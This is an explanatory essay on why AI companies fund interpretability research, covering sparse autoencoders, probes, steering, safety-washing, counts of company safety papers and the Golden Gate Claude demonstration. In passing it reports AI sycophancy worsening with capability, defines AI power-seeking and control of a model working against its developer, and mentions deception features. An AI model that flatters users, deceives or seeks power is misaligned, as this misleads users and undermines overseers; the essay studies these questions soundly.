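# The reputational and commercial value of interpretability research to AI companies

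## What interpretability is and why companies' motives are disputed

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an AI model by examining its internal computations. Universities, non-profits and a few specialised start-ups do this work, as do the companies that build the largest models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The usual argument for it is safety, since people who could see how a model arrives at its answers might catch deception or dangerous knowledge that ordinary testing misses. Some critics doubt that this is why companies fund it, and suspect that companies favour it because it improves their public image without slowing development, or because it will eventually improve their products.

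### Why a model is opaque to its makers

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of billions of numbers, which nobody picks by hand. Training sets them. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every number slightly so that the prediction would have been better, repeating this a huge number of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the text and the adjustment rule, but they don't write the steps by which the finished model summarises a contract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he wrote as chief executive of Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown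 more than they are built".

The company can print out every number in its model, so secrecy is not the problem. The numbers come without labels, and the method they carry out may be one that no person would have chosen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned a single simple task, modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

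Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the specific steps by which a model computes its outputs. Other interpretability methods have less ambitious goals, such as finding what information the model holds at some point in the computation. Both use mostly the same vocabulary.

### The basic vocabulary, with one example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" While the model processes this question, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Unlike the numbers set during training, activations change with every input. A real model produces thousands of them for each word at each stage of processing, but suppose this one produces only two, and that for this question they are 3 and 4.

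Each number usually stands for more than one thing. Barez and colleagues describe how single neurons (the units that each produce one activation) often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Suppose the first number in the toy model rises for questions about cleaning, the second rises for questions about cooking, and both rise together, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8, whenever the text concerns toxic gas. That proportion is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction that corresponds to a concept a person can name is a *feature*. The toy model now holds three concepts in two numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and Amodei explains that it lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons.

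It also makes the activations ambiguous. The pair (3, 4) could mean "toxic gas" at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 is 3 and 5 × 0.8 is 4. It could equally mean "cleaning" at strength 3 plus "cooking" at strength 4. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network whose job is to choose. Its training teaches it to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a very large set, from which it must then rebuild the original numbers. In a common version, training makes this total as small as possible:

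error in rebuilding the activations + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ fixes how much weight the second term gets. Both readings rebuild (3, 4) perfectly, but the first has a total strength of 5 and the second of 7, so training pushes the network towards "toxic gas". Nobody tells it what any feature means. Afterwards researchers look at which passages switch a feature on and write a label for it, and with large models they hand much of the labelling to another AI system. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

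A label is only a guess until someone tests it. One test is *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Doubling the "toxic gas" feature in the example changes the activations to (6, 8), and if the label is right, the chatbot should mention fumes more than the question calls for. Removing the feature may remove the warning about bleach and ammonia from the answer. Anthropic demonstrated steering publicly with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Successful steering doesn't show everywhere a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may represent refusal in other places too.

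A *probe* is a simpler device, a classifier that reads activations and predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful. The developer collects requests that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless, and a short calculation finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the probe flags any score above 3. The question about mixing cleaners scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the probe flags it. A question about carpet stains, with activations (4, 0), scores 2.4 and passes. But the person asking about cleaners wanted to avoid an accident. The probe had learned to detect toxic gas, which often goes along with the harmful intent the developer cared about.

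Probes take little extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. They are also a borderline case of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, class probes as "not mechanistic without causal intervention", meaning that a probe detects information without showing that the model uses it. A company can therefore profit from a probe without having reverse-engineered anything, and it is a mistake for critics or enthusiasts to count that profit towards mechanistic interpretability.

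### The disputed claim

The reputational form of the claim starts from how easily outsiders can appreciate the work. A company can show a labelled feature to a journalist or a minister, who needs little training to see that it is clever. The research also doesn't delay releases, unlike a rule that holds back a model until it passes some test. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called interpretability "legible", a way for people to show that they did some real work on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). Another suggested that AI companies' safety investment in general is partly a ploy to attract talent and look responsible to regulators.

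Both remarks appear beneath *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a short post that makes the commercial version of the claim by comparing interpretability to the American space programme. Landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists with peaceful ideals could end up serving the military. On this view, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks to make them safe are building tools that companies will use to spot inefficiencies in their models and ship better products. A reader objected that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that the spacecraft, which took a similar share, had little to do with missiles. If interpretability is similar, only part of the safety work would also help companies improve their products.

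Other replies disputed the claim about AI directly. One commenter held that nobody had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", and attributed its popularity to well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most alignment research doesn't offer. Another agreed that commercial incentives drive a large share of "safety" work at AI companies but doubted that companies fund interpretability as a direct commercial bet. These informal comments are weak evidence, but they do show that people who are generally suspicious of company safety work can still reject that suspicion for interpretability.

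The two forms of the suspicion are harder to reconcile than critics sometimes assume. If interpretability has done little for products, product revenue is a poor explanation of why companies fund it, and the suspicion has to rest on reputation. If it has done a lot for products, its value can hardly be only reputational. Each could be true of different work, which is a reason to examine cases individually.

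### Two meanings of safety-washing

Critics often accuse companies of *safety-washing*, a word with two senses. The older sense is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. In this sense, a company safety-washes when it misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that it gives safety a higher priority than it does. For instance, it might set up a safety team and feature the team in its publicity, but give it no power over releases. This charge is harder to prove than greenwashing because people can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what a company that took AI safety seriously would do.

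In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a bigger model that scores higher on a "safety" test, then report that the model is safer. To find out how often this could happen, the researchers took 26 chat models and their scores on twelve ordinary capability tests, including exam questions and school mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine each model's twelve scores into a single capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 100% for identical order to −100% for reversed order.

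The correlation with capability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how helpful a model's answers are. Some tests behaved differently. Resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −66.8%. About half of the safety tests tracked capability closely enough for the paper to call them open to safety-washing. The paper names public relations as one cause, along with the habit of treating anything by a safety team as safety research and the wish to please grant-makers.

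Ren and colleagues did not test interpretability. They left out transparency, the category that includes it, because that area had no well-established benchmarks. Citing their paper as evidence that interpretability is safety-washing is therefore a misreading. Their standard still applies to interpretability, however, and it counts work as safety progress if the work improves safety by more than a general increase in capability would have. Because interpretability has few agreed scores, it is as hard for a company to prove that its work helped as it is for a critic to prove that it didn't.

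### Why a benefit to the company settles little

Interpretability research can earn a company money and still improve safety, just as brakes still stop the car when a carmaker advertises them. One person can also have both commercial and safety motives. In his essay, Amodei warns about AI systems that deceive their makers, urges rival companies to spend more on interpretability, and tells them that Anthropic will use it to seek a "unique advantage" in the market. Commercial use might even protect the safety work, since a company that earns money from models it can inspect has a reason to keep them inspectable.

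An essay on "ethics washing" in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) allows that in-house ethics work at technology companies may have some instrumental value, but objects that companies use it for profit and reputation while presenting it as a cure-all in the public interest. It also argues that research a company commissions, funds and keeps behind closed doors will mainly serve the company. That last claim seems too strong for interpretability, where companies publish a good deal and outsiders can test some of it on models that anyone may download. But even when a finding is true, the criticism raises the question of how much weight the company puts on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, similarly warns that people who overestimate these techniques may draw resources away from other safety work or trust AI systems more than they should.

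Economic incentives may also keep companies from thoroughly studying or publicising findings that could hurt their products in the market or with regulators, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Even if each published result is sound, the published research as a whole can give too favourable a picture of the products.

### What to ask of each case

Because motive settles so little, it is more useful to ask narrower questions, such as whom the company wanted to reach, whether the research changed a product or a decision, and what would have happened without the research.

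The audience is often the easiest to establish. A public demonstration is aimed at the public, and a technical paper at other researchers and possible recruits. An internal tool has no outside audience until the company describes it, for example in a system card, the report on tests and risks that it publishes with a new model. A large audience makes reputation a more plausible part of the reason for the work, though it doesn't make a finding false.

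Evidence that interpretability research changed a product or a release is scarcer, and its absence is a weak guide to a company's motives. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the field doesn't sufficiently reward researchers for demonstrating practical value, and it lacks the benchmarks that give quick feedback elsewhere in machine learning. A company paper that altered no product and delayed no release may therefore be ordinary research, like that of universities with nothing to sell. When research does lead to a change, a cheaper chatbot supports the commercial claim, and a flaw that the company found and fixed before release supports the safety case.

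The last question is about counterfactual contribution, the difference the research made compared with what would have happened anyway. Answering it requires a baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that the new one has to beat. The developer with the question about cleaning products could have had a second model read it, or searched it for a list of suspicious words. If either method catches the same requests at the same price, the probe has added nothing. Outsiders can rarely run that comparison on a company's own models. When the commenter on *a rocket interpretability analogy* denied that interpretability had made any major difference to capabilities, another asked how sure he was that he would know if it had contributed to some improvement in training.

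## The argument from incentives

Outsiders can't see how an AI company divides its research budget, but they can see which papers it publishes and ask what it stood to gain from each kind of work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did both for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help governments and philanthropists fund safety research that companies would otherwise neglect. Interpretability was one of the eleven topics they covered, so they had no special reason to discredit or defend it.

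### Counting the papers

Delaney and colleagues studied "safe AI development", meaning the development of AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accident. They read existing research agendas, consulted experts, and settled on eleven categories of technical work. They counted papers on safe AI development that came out between January 2022 and July 2024, if one of the three companies had published the paper on its website or the first author listed one of them as an employer. They searched the websites by hand and used a program to search a public server for preprints (papers posted before peer review) with certain words in their titles. They put each of the resulting 80 papers into the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their sorting.

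For each category, they also asked whether the research would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation, or make its AI systems more useful. The table shows the counts and their judgement on usefulness, the incentive that matters most for whether safety work slows a company down.

| Category | Papers | Would it make the company's AI more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 31 (39%) | Yes, this is its largest benefit |
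| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Indirectly, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 (13%) | Yes, by allowing higher-stakes uses, sometimes at a cost in peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Possibly, since testers learn how to draw more out of a model |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | No, and some versions could limit capabilities and economic value |
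| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Yes, significantly |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 (3%) | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | No, except that less risky systems can go into more settings |
| Model organisms (simple models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 1 (1%) | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, as AI agents spread |
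| Control (containing a model that may be working against its developer) | 0 | No, except by making more systems deployable |

The table and the heading in Delaney and colleagues' report both give 19 interpretability papers, but the text credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17 papers in this category". Delaney and colleagues issued a corrected version of the report, finished on 25 September 2024, because a fault in their code had excluded some relevant papers. The IAPS web page for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives 61 papers in eight categories, which look like the figures from before the correction. The 17 may be left over from the same version, though that is a guess. The discrepancy has little effect on Anthropic's share of the papers, which is 71% if it wrote 12 of 17, 63% if it wrote 12 of 19, and 74% if it also wrote the two papers that the text leaves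 out.

After *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) drew LessWrong readers' attention to the report, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a more serious objection. He said the data missed about half of his employer's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he considered as good as some of the short Anthropic updates in the count, and two more papers that he said would qualify if interpretability were defined as broadly as human feedback. Delaney answered that most of the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. He had excluded the blog posts but counted Anthropic's updates because he let each company decide what counted as a paper, and Anthropic's website called its updates papers.

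If all seven items belong on the list, interpretability accounts for 26 of 87 entries (30%), and Anthropic's share of those 26 falls to between 46% and 54%. Interpretability was still a large part of published safety work, but whether Anthropic published most of it depends on what counts as a paper. The 30% isn't a better estimate than the 24%, because nobody has made the same correction for OpenAI or for the other categories.

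Companies' choices about what to publish probably bias the count the other way. Delaney and colleagues could count only published work, and they note that interpretability is "relatively unproblematic to publish", whereas some robustness research would teach attackers how to defeat a company's defences. Companies may also keep work that improves products secret because competitors would copy it. The 24% could therefore overstate how much of the companies' safety effort goes into interpretability, even if it understates the number of papers. Stein-Perlman also objected that counting papers ignores their quality. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of a leading paper on AI control, agreed in the replies that counting isn't a good strategy.

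### Customers, recruits and regulators

Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to have weak reputational effects, at least in the near future, because it would be less visible to most customers than other safety work. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case. Research that prevents a chatbot from insulting people protects the company's reputation because such incidents make the news, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker has labelled its internal features.

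They expected a larger effect on hiring, because technically trained people can see when interpretability work is impressive. A company competing for a small number of researchers might value this more than public goodwill. Citations are a rough measure of researchers' attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts about 62 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, after adjusting for shared authorship, and 969 from Google DeepMind. In safety and reliability research, though, Anthropic and OpenAI led on total citations, followed by Google DeepMind, and each had far more than the leading American universities in the comparison. These citation figures cover all safety and reliability research, not just interpretability, and they don't show that anybody applied for a job, but they do show that a company can get a lot of attention from researchers with few papers.

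Delaney and colleagues also suggested that the interpretability papers reflect "the values and history of Anthropic" more than corporate incentives in general. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their decision to leave companies' values out of the analysis, which they made because it was unclear how a founder's concern about AI risk would turn into a preference for one research topic over another. Leaving values out works if the three companies behave alike, but incentives that all three share can't fully explain why one of them writes most of the papers.

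Regulation could encourage or discourage a company's interpretability research. Several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require companies to explain certain decisions made by AI, and Amodei also mentions such requirements in his essay. Delaney and colleagues imagine a law that forbids a driverless car to consider the demographic details of pedestrians when it models a crash. A manufacturer would struggle to prove compliance without looking inside the system. A company that expects such laws has a reason to get ahead of its rivals in interpretability, but one that hopes to avoid them has a reason to hold back, since lawmakers can hardly demand an explanation that nobody knows how to give, and progress might bring the laws sooner.

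Interpretability research can also benefit AI companies politically, by providing an argument against regulation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the British House of Lords that, although advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and cite it as an example of using modest progress in interpretability to lobby against regulation. They also warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. This warning carries extra weight because some of them work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, and one submission doesn't show that an AI company funds interpretability in order to lobby against regulation.

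The remaining incentive is usefulness. Delaney and colleagues thought that understanding models better would speed up the science of deep learning and so make useful systems easier to design. They called the benefit indirect, because nobody knew which capabilities it would unlock, but thought it could be significant. The argument relies on engineers usually finding a system easier to improve when they understand it. Delaney and colleagues offered little evidence that this had already happened with language models.

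### Comparing interpretability with research on power-seeking

If companies like interpretability because it doesn't slow them down, we should expect them to avoid safety research that does. Research on power-seeking is the best comparison in the count. An AI system seeks power, in this sense, when it gathers money, computing resources or influence because these would help with almost any goal. Delaney and colleagues found three papers on power-seeking and 19 on interpretability.

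Delaney and colleagues start their explanation from what customers want. A company might sell an AI system to manage a supply chain, which requires the system to make complex plans and keep pursuing its objectives when something goes wrong. People who study power-seeking worry about these same tendencies. A technique that forbade the system to acquire resources, or made it less confident in pursuing a goal, could make it worse at the job. Delaney and colleagues wrote that such work "could significantly limit the capabilities and economic value of AI systems", and that companies therefore have less reason to do it. A researcher can study the same system's activations without changing what it does, and the company gains if the study turns up something that improves the product.

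The rest of the table fits this account only in part. Human feedback, which has the clearest commercial benefit, has the most papers, and unlearning and safety by design, which offer companies little, have two each. But honest AI has only three papers, although Delaney and colleagues thought it would make AI systems far more useful, and multi-agent safety has none, although companies are keen to sell agents that work together. Some of this mismatch is an artefact of the search, which missed relevant multi-agent work by DeepMind. Companies may also leave useful work on honesty unpublished. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

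A rival explanation for the three papers on power-seeking has nothing to do with profit. In 2024 there were few real examples of AI systems seeking power, and it's hard to run experiments on something that hardly occurs. Delaney and colleagues say that empirical research would become easier if the behaviour appeared. Interpretability researchers never had this problem, since any trained model has activations to study. One would expect the gap between 19 and 3 whether companies were avoiding research that limits their products or researchers were choosing topics on which they could make progress.

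The claim that interpretability doesn't slow a company down is also truer of the research than of its possible results. Delaney and colleagues observe, in discussing model organisms, that a company is more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident if it demonstrably knew how its products might be unsafe. They don't apply the point to interpretability, but it should apply there too. If a team finds that a feature for deceiving the user is active when it shouldn't be, its employer has a legal problem and perhaps a reason to delay the product. If interpretability has seldom slowed a release, this may be because it seldom finds anything clear enough to act on. In that case, the research will become more inconvenient for the company that funds it as the methods improve.

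### The quarrel over the rocket analogy

Delaney and colleagues considered companies, while *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a post from October 2024, considers the researchers. It notes that the space race took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak, and raises the question of how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could tell themselves that they were serving science and not the military. On this account, interpretability researchers draw the same comfort from believing that they are doing "pure alignment research to save the world".

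The argument applies even to sincere researchers, because the incentive affects who gets money, colleagues and prestige, and people then drift towards whatever work is growing. That makes the claim more plausible than an accusation of bad faith, but also harder to refute, since honest researchers' testimony about their own motives doesn't count against it. The author advises researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" rather than whether they can think of a story in which it does good.

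The post rests on two factual claims, one of which is that interpretability increasingly dominates the field of alignment. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, at least if measured by share of papers. It reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models, such as robustness and defence, rose from 18% to 60%. It links the change to the arrival of chatbots, which companies need to defend against hostile users. If these figures reflect commercial pressure at all, they do so in the growth of work on attacks and constraints. However, the category of interpreting and understanding models is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and the figures don't separate companies from universities.

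The other claim is that interpretability helps companies build more capable systems. The post's main evidence is a remark by the designers of a new network architecture, who had used interpretability benchmarks. How much those benchmarks contributed is disputed. The commenter who denied that interpretability had made any major counterfactual difference to capabilities added that he wouldn't take a paper introducing a technique as the main evidence that it was any good.

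Another commenter offered to bet against him, arguing that Chris Olah's research had improved how a huge number of people think about deep learning, which had probably led to better models. He compared the research to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the field's best contributors love. The book surely helped, though nobody can name a breakthrough that came from it.

The first commenter doubted the history, saying that he couldn't go into much detail but that the most important intuitions seemed to him to come from elsewhere. He also argued that the textbook comparison worked against the post. No single company can capture or even trace a benefit spread thinly over a whole field, and organisations tend to underfund work of this kind. The people who do it often do it as "a labor of love". Even if interpretability had helped everyone build better models, that wouldn't explain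 why a profit-seeking company pays for it.

His opponent thought that this underrated companies, because the leaders of successful ones, such as Amazon and Facebook, make investments that take years to produce returns. The reply was that such leaders usually have exceptional foresight about one or two things, while the rest of the company reverts to short-term incentives. Neither offered evidence about an AI company's budget. The denial deserves some weight because it came from someone who apparently knew things he couldn't discuss, but for the same reason nobody else can check it. It also dates from October 2024, and interpretability may have become more useful since. The same commenter thought it probably would, but was unsure that it would ever be a better route to capable models than working on capabilities.

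Interpretability had not done much for safety either. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice, and that companies still mostly trained, tested and debugged their models without looking inside them. Barez and colleagues, more recently, find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the serious failures that other methods miss. Companies that funded interpretability in 2024 were therefore paying mostly for benefits they expected later, or for something other than the tools.

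### Why else a company might pay for it

The replies to the post contain other explanations. The commenter who denied any contribution to capabilities thought researchers simply prefer projects with quick feedback, and called alignment research without it "utterly soul grinding". He agreed that the field may be like someone looking for lost keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see, but thought this needed no commercial explanation. Another commenter, who had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, said that interpretability's projects look cleaner and that it seems less strange to academics.

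A related suggestion is that the leaders of AI companies may favour interpretability because they can judge its quality, even if they don't expect it to make money. Most of them know machine learning, and interpretability looks like machine learning, with models, experiments and graphs. They can tell good work from bad, which is hard for them to do with abstract theorising about the goals of future AI. An objection in the same thread is that many other research directions also look like machine learning, and most of them get little attention.

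The most commercial of the rival explanations is about hiring. One commenter argued that interpretability gives people better training for ordinary, highly paid machine-learning jobs than any other alignment research does, so young researchers can choose it without risking their careers. He thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsor internships and mentoring in interpretability because these fit their normal hiring and because some recruits will end up improving the companies' main products. He mentioned MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

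A sceptic pointed out that this combines two claims. He thought it likely that newcomers choose interpretability for the sake of their careers, but doubted that companies fund it to produce engineers for other teams. He didn't believe that Google DeepMind supported Neel Nanda's mentoring in MATS for this reason, though he found it plausible as an explicit motive for hiring interns and junior staff on Anthropic's interpretability team. The other commenter partly conceded the point about Nanda, who he thought had unusual freedom, but insisted that Google DeepMind would be less happy about staff taking time to mentor if machine-learning researchers didn't respect the results. A third person wondered whether the causation ran the other way, with people who already had machine-learning experience drifting towards the kind of alignment research that uses it.

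Safety work can also help a company recruit without any transfer between teams. The sceptic suggested that companies may subsidise safety work in general as good publicity. He thought this mostly affected employees who care about safety and the community from which companies recruit, and affected the general public less. He added that a safety team can reduce the cost of regulation, both by helping the company comply and by making the rules lighter. He guessed from personal experience that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for company staff whose stated purpose is preventing AI catastrophes. This agrees with Delaney and colleagues' conclusion about reputation, though neither he nor they had data on hiring.

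In a later review, the post's author granted some of this, citing the training of people for normal machine-learning jobs and the ease with which companies can evaluate the work. The author still mostly stood by the main claim, describing it as the view that interpretability is insufficient to save the world and has "strong potential" to increase capabilities. This is much weaker than the explanation in the post, because a technology can have strong potential to help companies without that being the reason they pay for it.

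### Which explanation fits

Several of these explanations predict that companies will publish many interpretability papers, so the number of papers alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. Their other predictions differ.

If commercial incentives were the main cause, companies should devote a larger share of their safety research to interpretability than researchers with nothing to sell do. The available figures give no sign of this. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24% of the company papers counted by Delaney and colleagues, while *Whose Safety?* puts "interpretability and understanding" at 32.5% of the whole field's safety papers in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the categories and years differ and the field includes company papers. The figures fit the view that researchers everywhere choose topics where they can make progress, as does the fall of agent foundations, the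 most theoretical kind of safety research, from 17.6% to 0.6% of safety papers over five years. Career prospects could produce a similar pattern, though, since university students may be hoping for jobs at AI companies.

A company that valued interpretability mainly as a way to build better models should keep its best results secret, while one that wanted admiration from researchers would publish them. Companies did publish, which favours recruiting and reputation over product gains as the motive, though it also fits a sincere wish to help the field. This evidence is limited because outsiders don't know what the companies kept back. If companies began to withhold interpretability work while continuing to publish other safety research, that would be stronger evidence that they valued it for their products. A general decline in publishing wouldn't count, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance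 Research* reports some evidence that companies published less AI research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

The training explanation is the easiest to test. It predicts that people hired for interpretability move to product and capabilities teams more often than people hired for other safety work. A company could settle this with its staff records, and public career histories might give a rough answer. If interpretability staff mostly stay in interpretability, the company may still use their work to attract people, but it isn't running a training scheme. Testing whether the work attracts people would require asking new recruits in unrelated teams whether the company's interpretability research affected their choice of employer.

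Google DeepMind and OpenAI need customers, recruits and friendly regulators as much as Anthropic does. If Anthropic really published well over half of the three companies' interpretability papers, something particular to Anthropic explains the difference, such as its founders' beliefs or the kind of researcher it hopes to hire. These two are hard to separate, because a company founded by people who worry about AI will want to hire others who do, and will attract them with research they admire. Conmy's corrections make the difference between the companies smaller, which reduces the need for such an explanation.

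The best evidence of a company's motives would be its response if a simpler and cheaper method did a job better than interpretability. A company that wanted only the product gain would cut the team. One that wanted recruits or prestige would keep it for as long as outsiders remained impressed, and one that sincerely expected interpretability to matter for safety in ten years would also keep it. To tell the last two apart, observers would have to see what the company does when its researchers find something unwelcome in a model that is ready for sale.

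## Golden Gate Claude and the charge of safety-washing

Anthropic's most famous interpretability research reached the public in May 2024 as a technical paper, a *New York Times* article and a chatbot that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. On the day the paper came out, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote that he was beginning to suspect the company of safety-washing. Accusations about motive are usually hard to test, but Casper had published ten predictions about the paper sixteen days earlier, so readers could see what he had expected and where he thought Anthropic fell short.

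### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The paper was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). Eight months earlier, researchers at Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find understandable features in a language model with only one layer of processing. That model was far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and the main worry was that the method would be impractical on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues therefore tried it on the same version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using.

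Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and these reconstructed at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

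Amodei's figure of over 30 million features matches the largest SAE's total of 34 million, which includes inactive features. About 65% of the 34 million never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues put the number of live features at about 12 million. Some of the others may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample.

One feature responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name ("rihgt") in a short Python program, similar bugs in two other programming languages, division by zero and invalid inputs. It did not respond to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the researchers set the feature to a high value while the model read a correct program, the model reported an error that didn't exist. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.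 With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although Templeton and colleagues say this result depended on the details of the prompt.

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, biological weapons and security holes in software. These features made the paper look relevant to safety, but the researchers called their work "very preliminary" and warned readers against making too much of the features. A model that can write a crime novel needs some representation of lying, so having a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies to its users.

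To check a feature's label, Anthropic's researchers first tested whether the concept was present when the feature was active. They had another of the company's models, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand examples for each of four features. The strongest activations matched their labels well and the weaker ones less well. The researchers chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and say they don't represent the whole set. In a fairer comparison, they took 100 features and 100 neurons at random and found that the features were easier to interpret on average.

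*Scaling Monosemanticity* had no rigorous way to measure whether a feature for an abstract concept activates every time that concept appears, and left this to future work. It did test how completely the features covered what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the paper found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest sparse autoencoder. It estimates that finding a separate feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

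### The demonstration and its audience

Templeton and colleagues also steered the model with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, though they had trained the SAE only on text. They clamped the feature, holding it at ten times its highest observed value regardless of what the user typed. The model then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

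The toy model with two activations shows how extreme this intervention is. Its "toxic gas" feature had a strength of 5 for the question about cleaning products, which corresponds to activations of 3 and 4. If 5 were the highest strength ever observed, clamping the feature at ten times that would add 30 and 40 to the two activations, whatever the user asked. Every later stage of the model would then receive numbers far outside their usual range.

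Later that week the company offered the altered model to the public for 24 hours. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic said that if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving over the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The company said it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have", and added that the same technique could strengthen or weaken safety-related features, so further research might make models safer.

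People who followed AI enjoyed Golden Gate Claude. The software developer Simon Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird" on his blog, in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), after it suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican. A year later, in his notes on an Anthropic event, *Live blog* (2025), he called the demonstration "fantastic" and wished the company would release another.

Willison's notes from the event also contain the best evidence about why the demonstration happened. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had pushed for the launch in his second week running products at Anthropic. The demonstration was open to anyone with an account, and at least one copy of Anthropic's announcement carries the label "Product". These facts are good evidence that publicity was part of the purpose, but they reveal little about why Templeton and colleagues had spent months on the research,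 since Krieger joined when the work was almost finished.

It is not known whether the demonstration won Anthropic any customers. Four months later, Delaney and colleagues judged that interpretability would do little for a company's reputation with most customers, and they may still have been right about the field as a whole. Golden Gate Claude was easy to enjoy because it was a joke anyone could understand, and few findings about activations can be turned into one. Willison is also someone Anthropic would want to impress anyway, since he builds software with language models and writes about them for others who do.

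In the announcement, Anthropic distinguished steering from telling the chatbot to pretend to be a bridge and from training it further on new examples, and called steering a "precise, surgical change". The phrase is a fair description of the method, because the researchers altered only one known direction in the activations, but a less fair description of the results. The change spoiled the chatbot's answers to most questions, and Anthropic itself warned that the model might behave in jarring ways.

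The boundaries of a feature depend partly on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, but it split into two features in the next SAE and eleven in the largest. Their bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and nearby tourist attractions. An SAE of a different size would have given the company a somewhat different feature to steer with.

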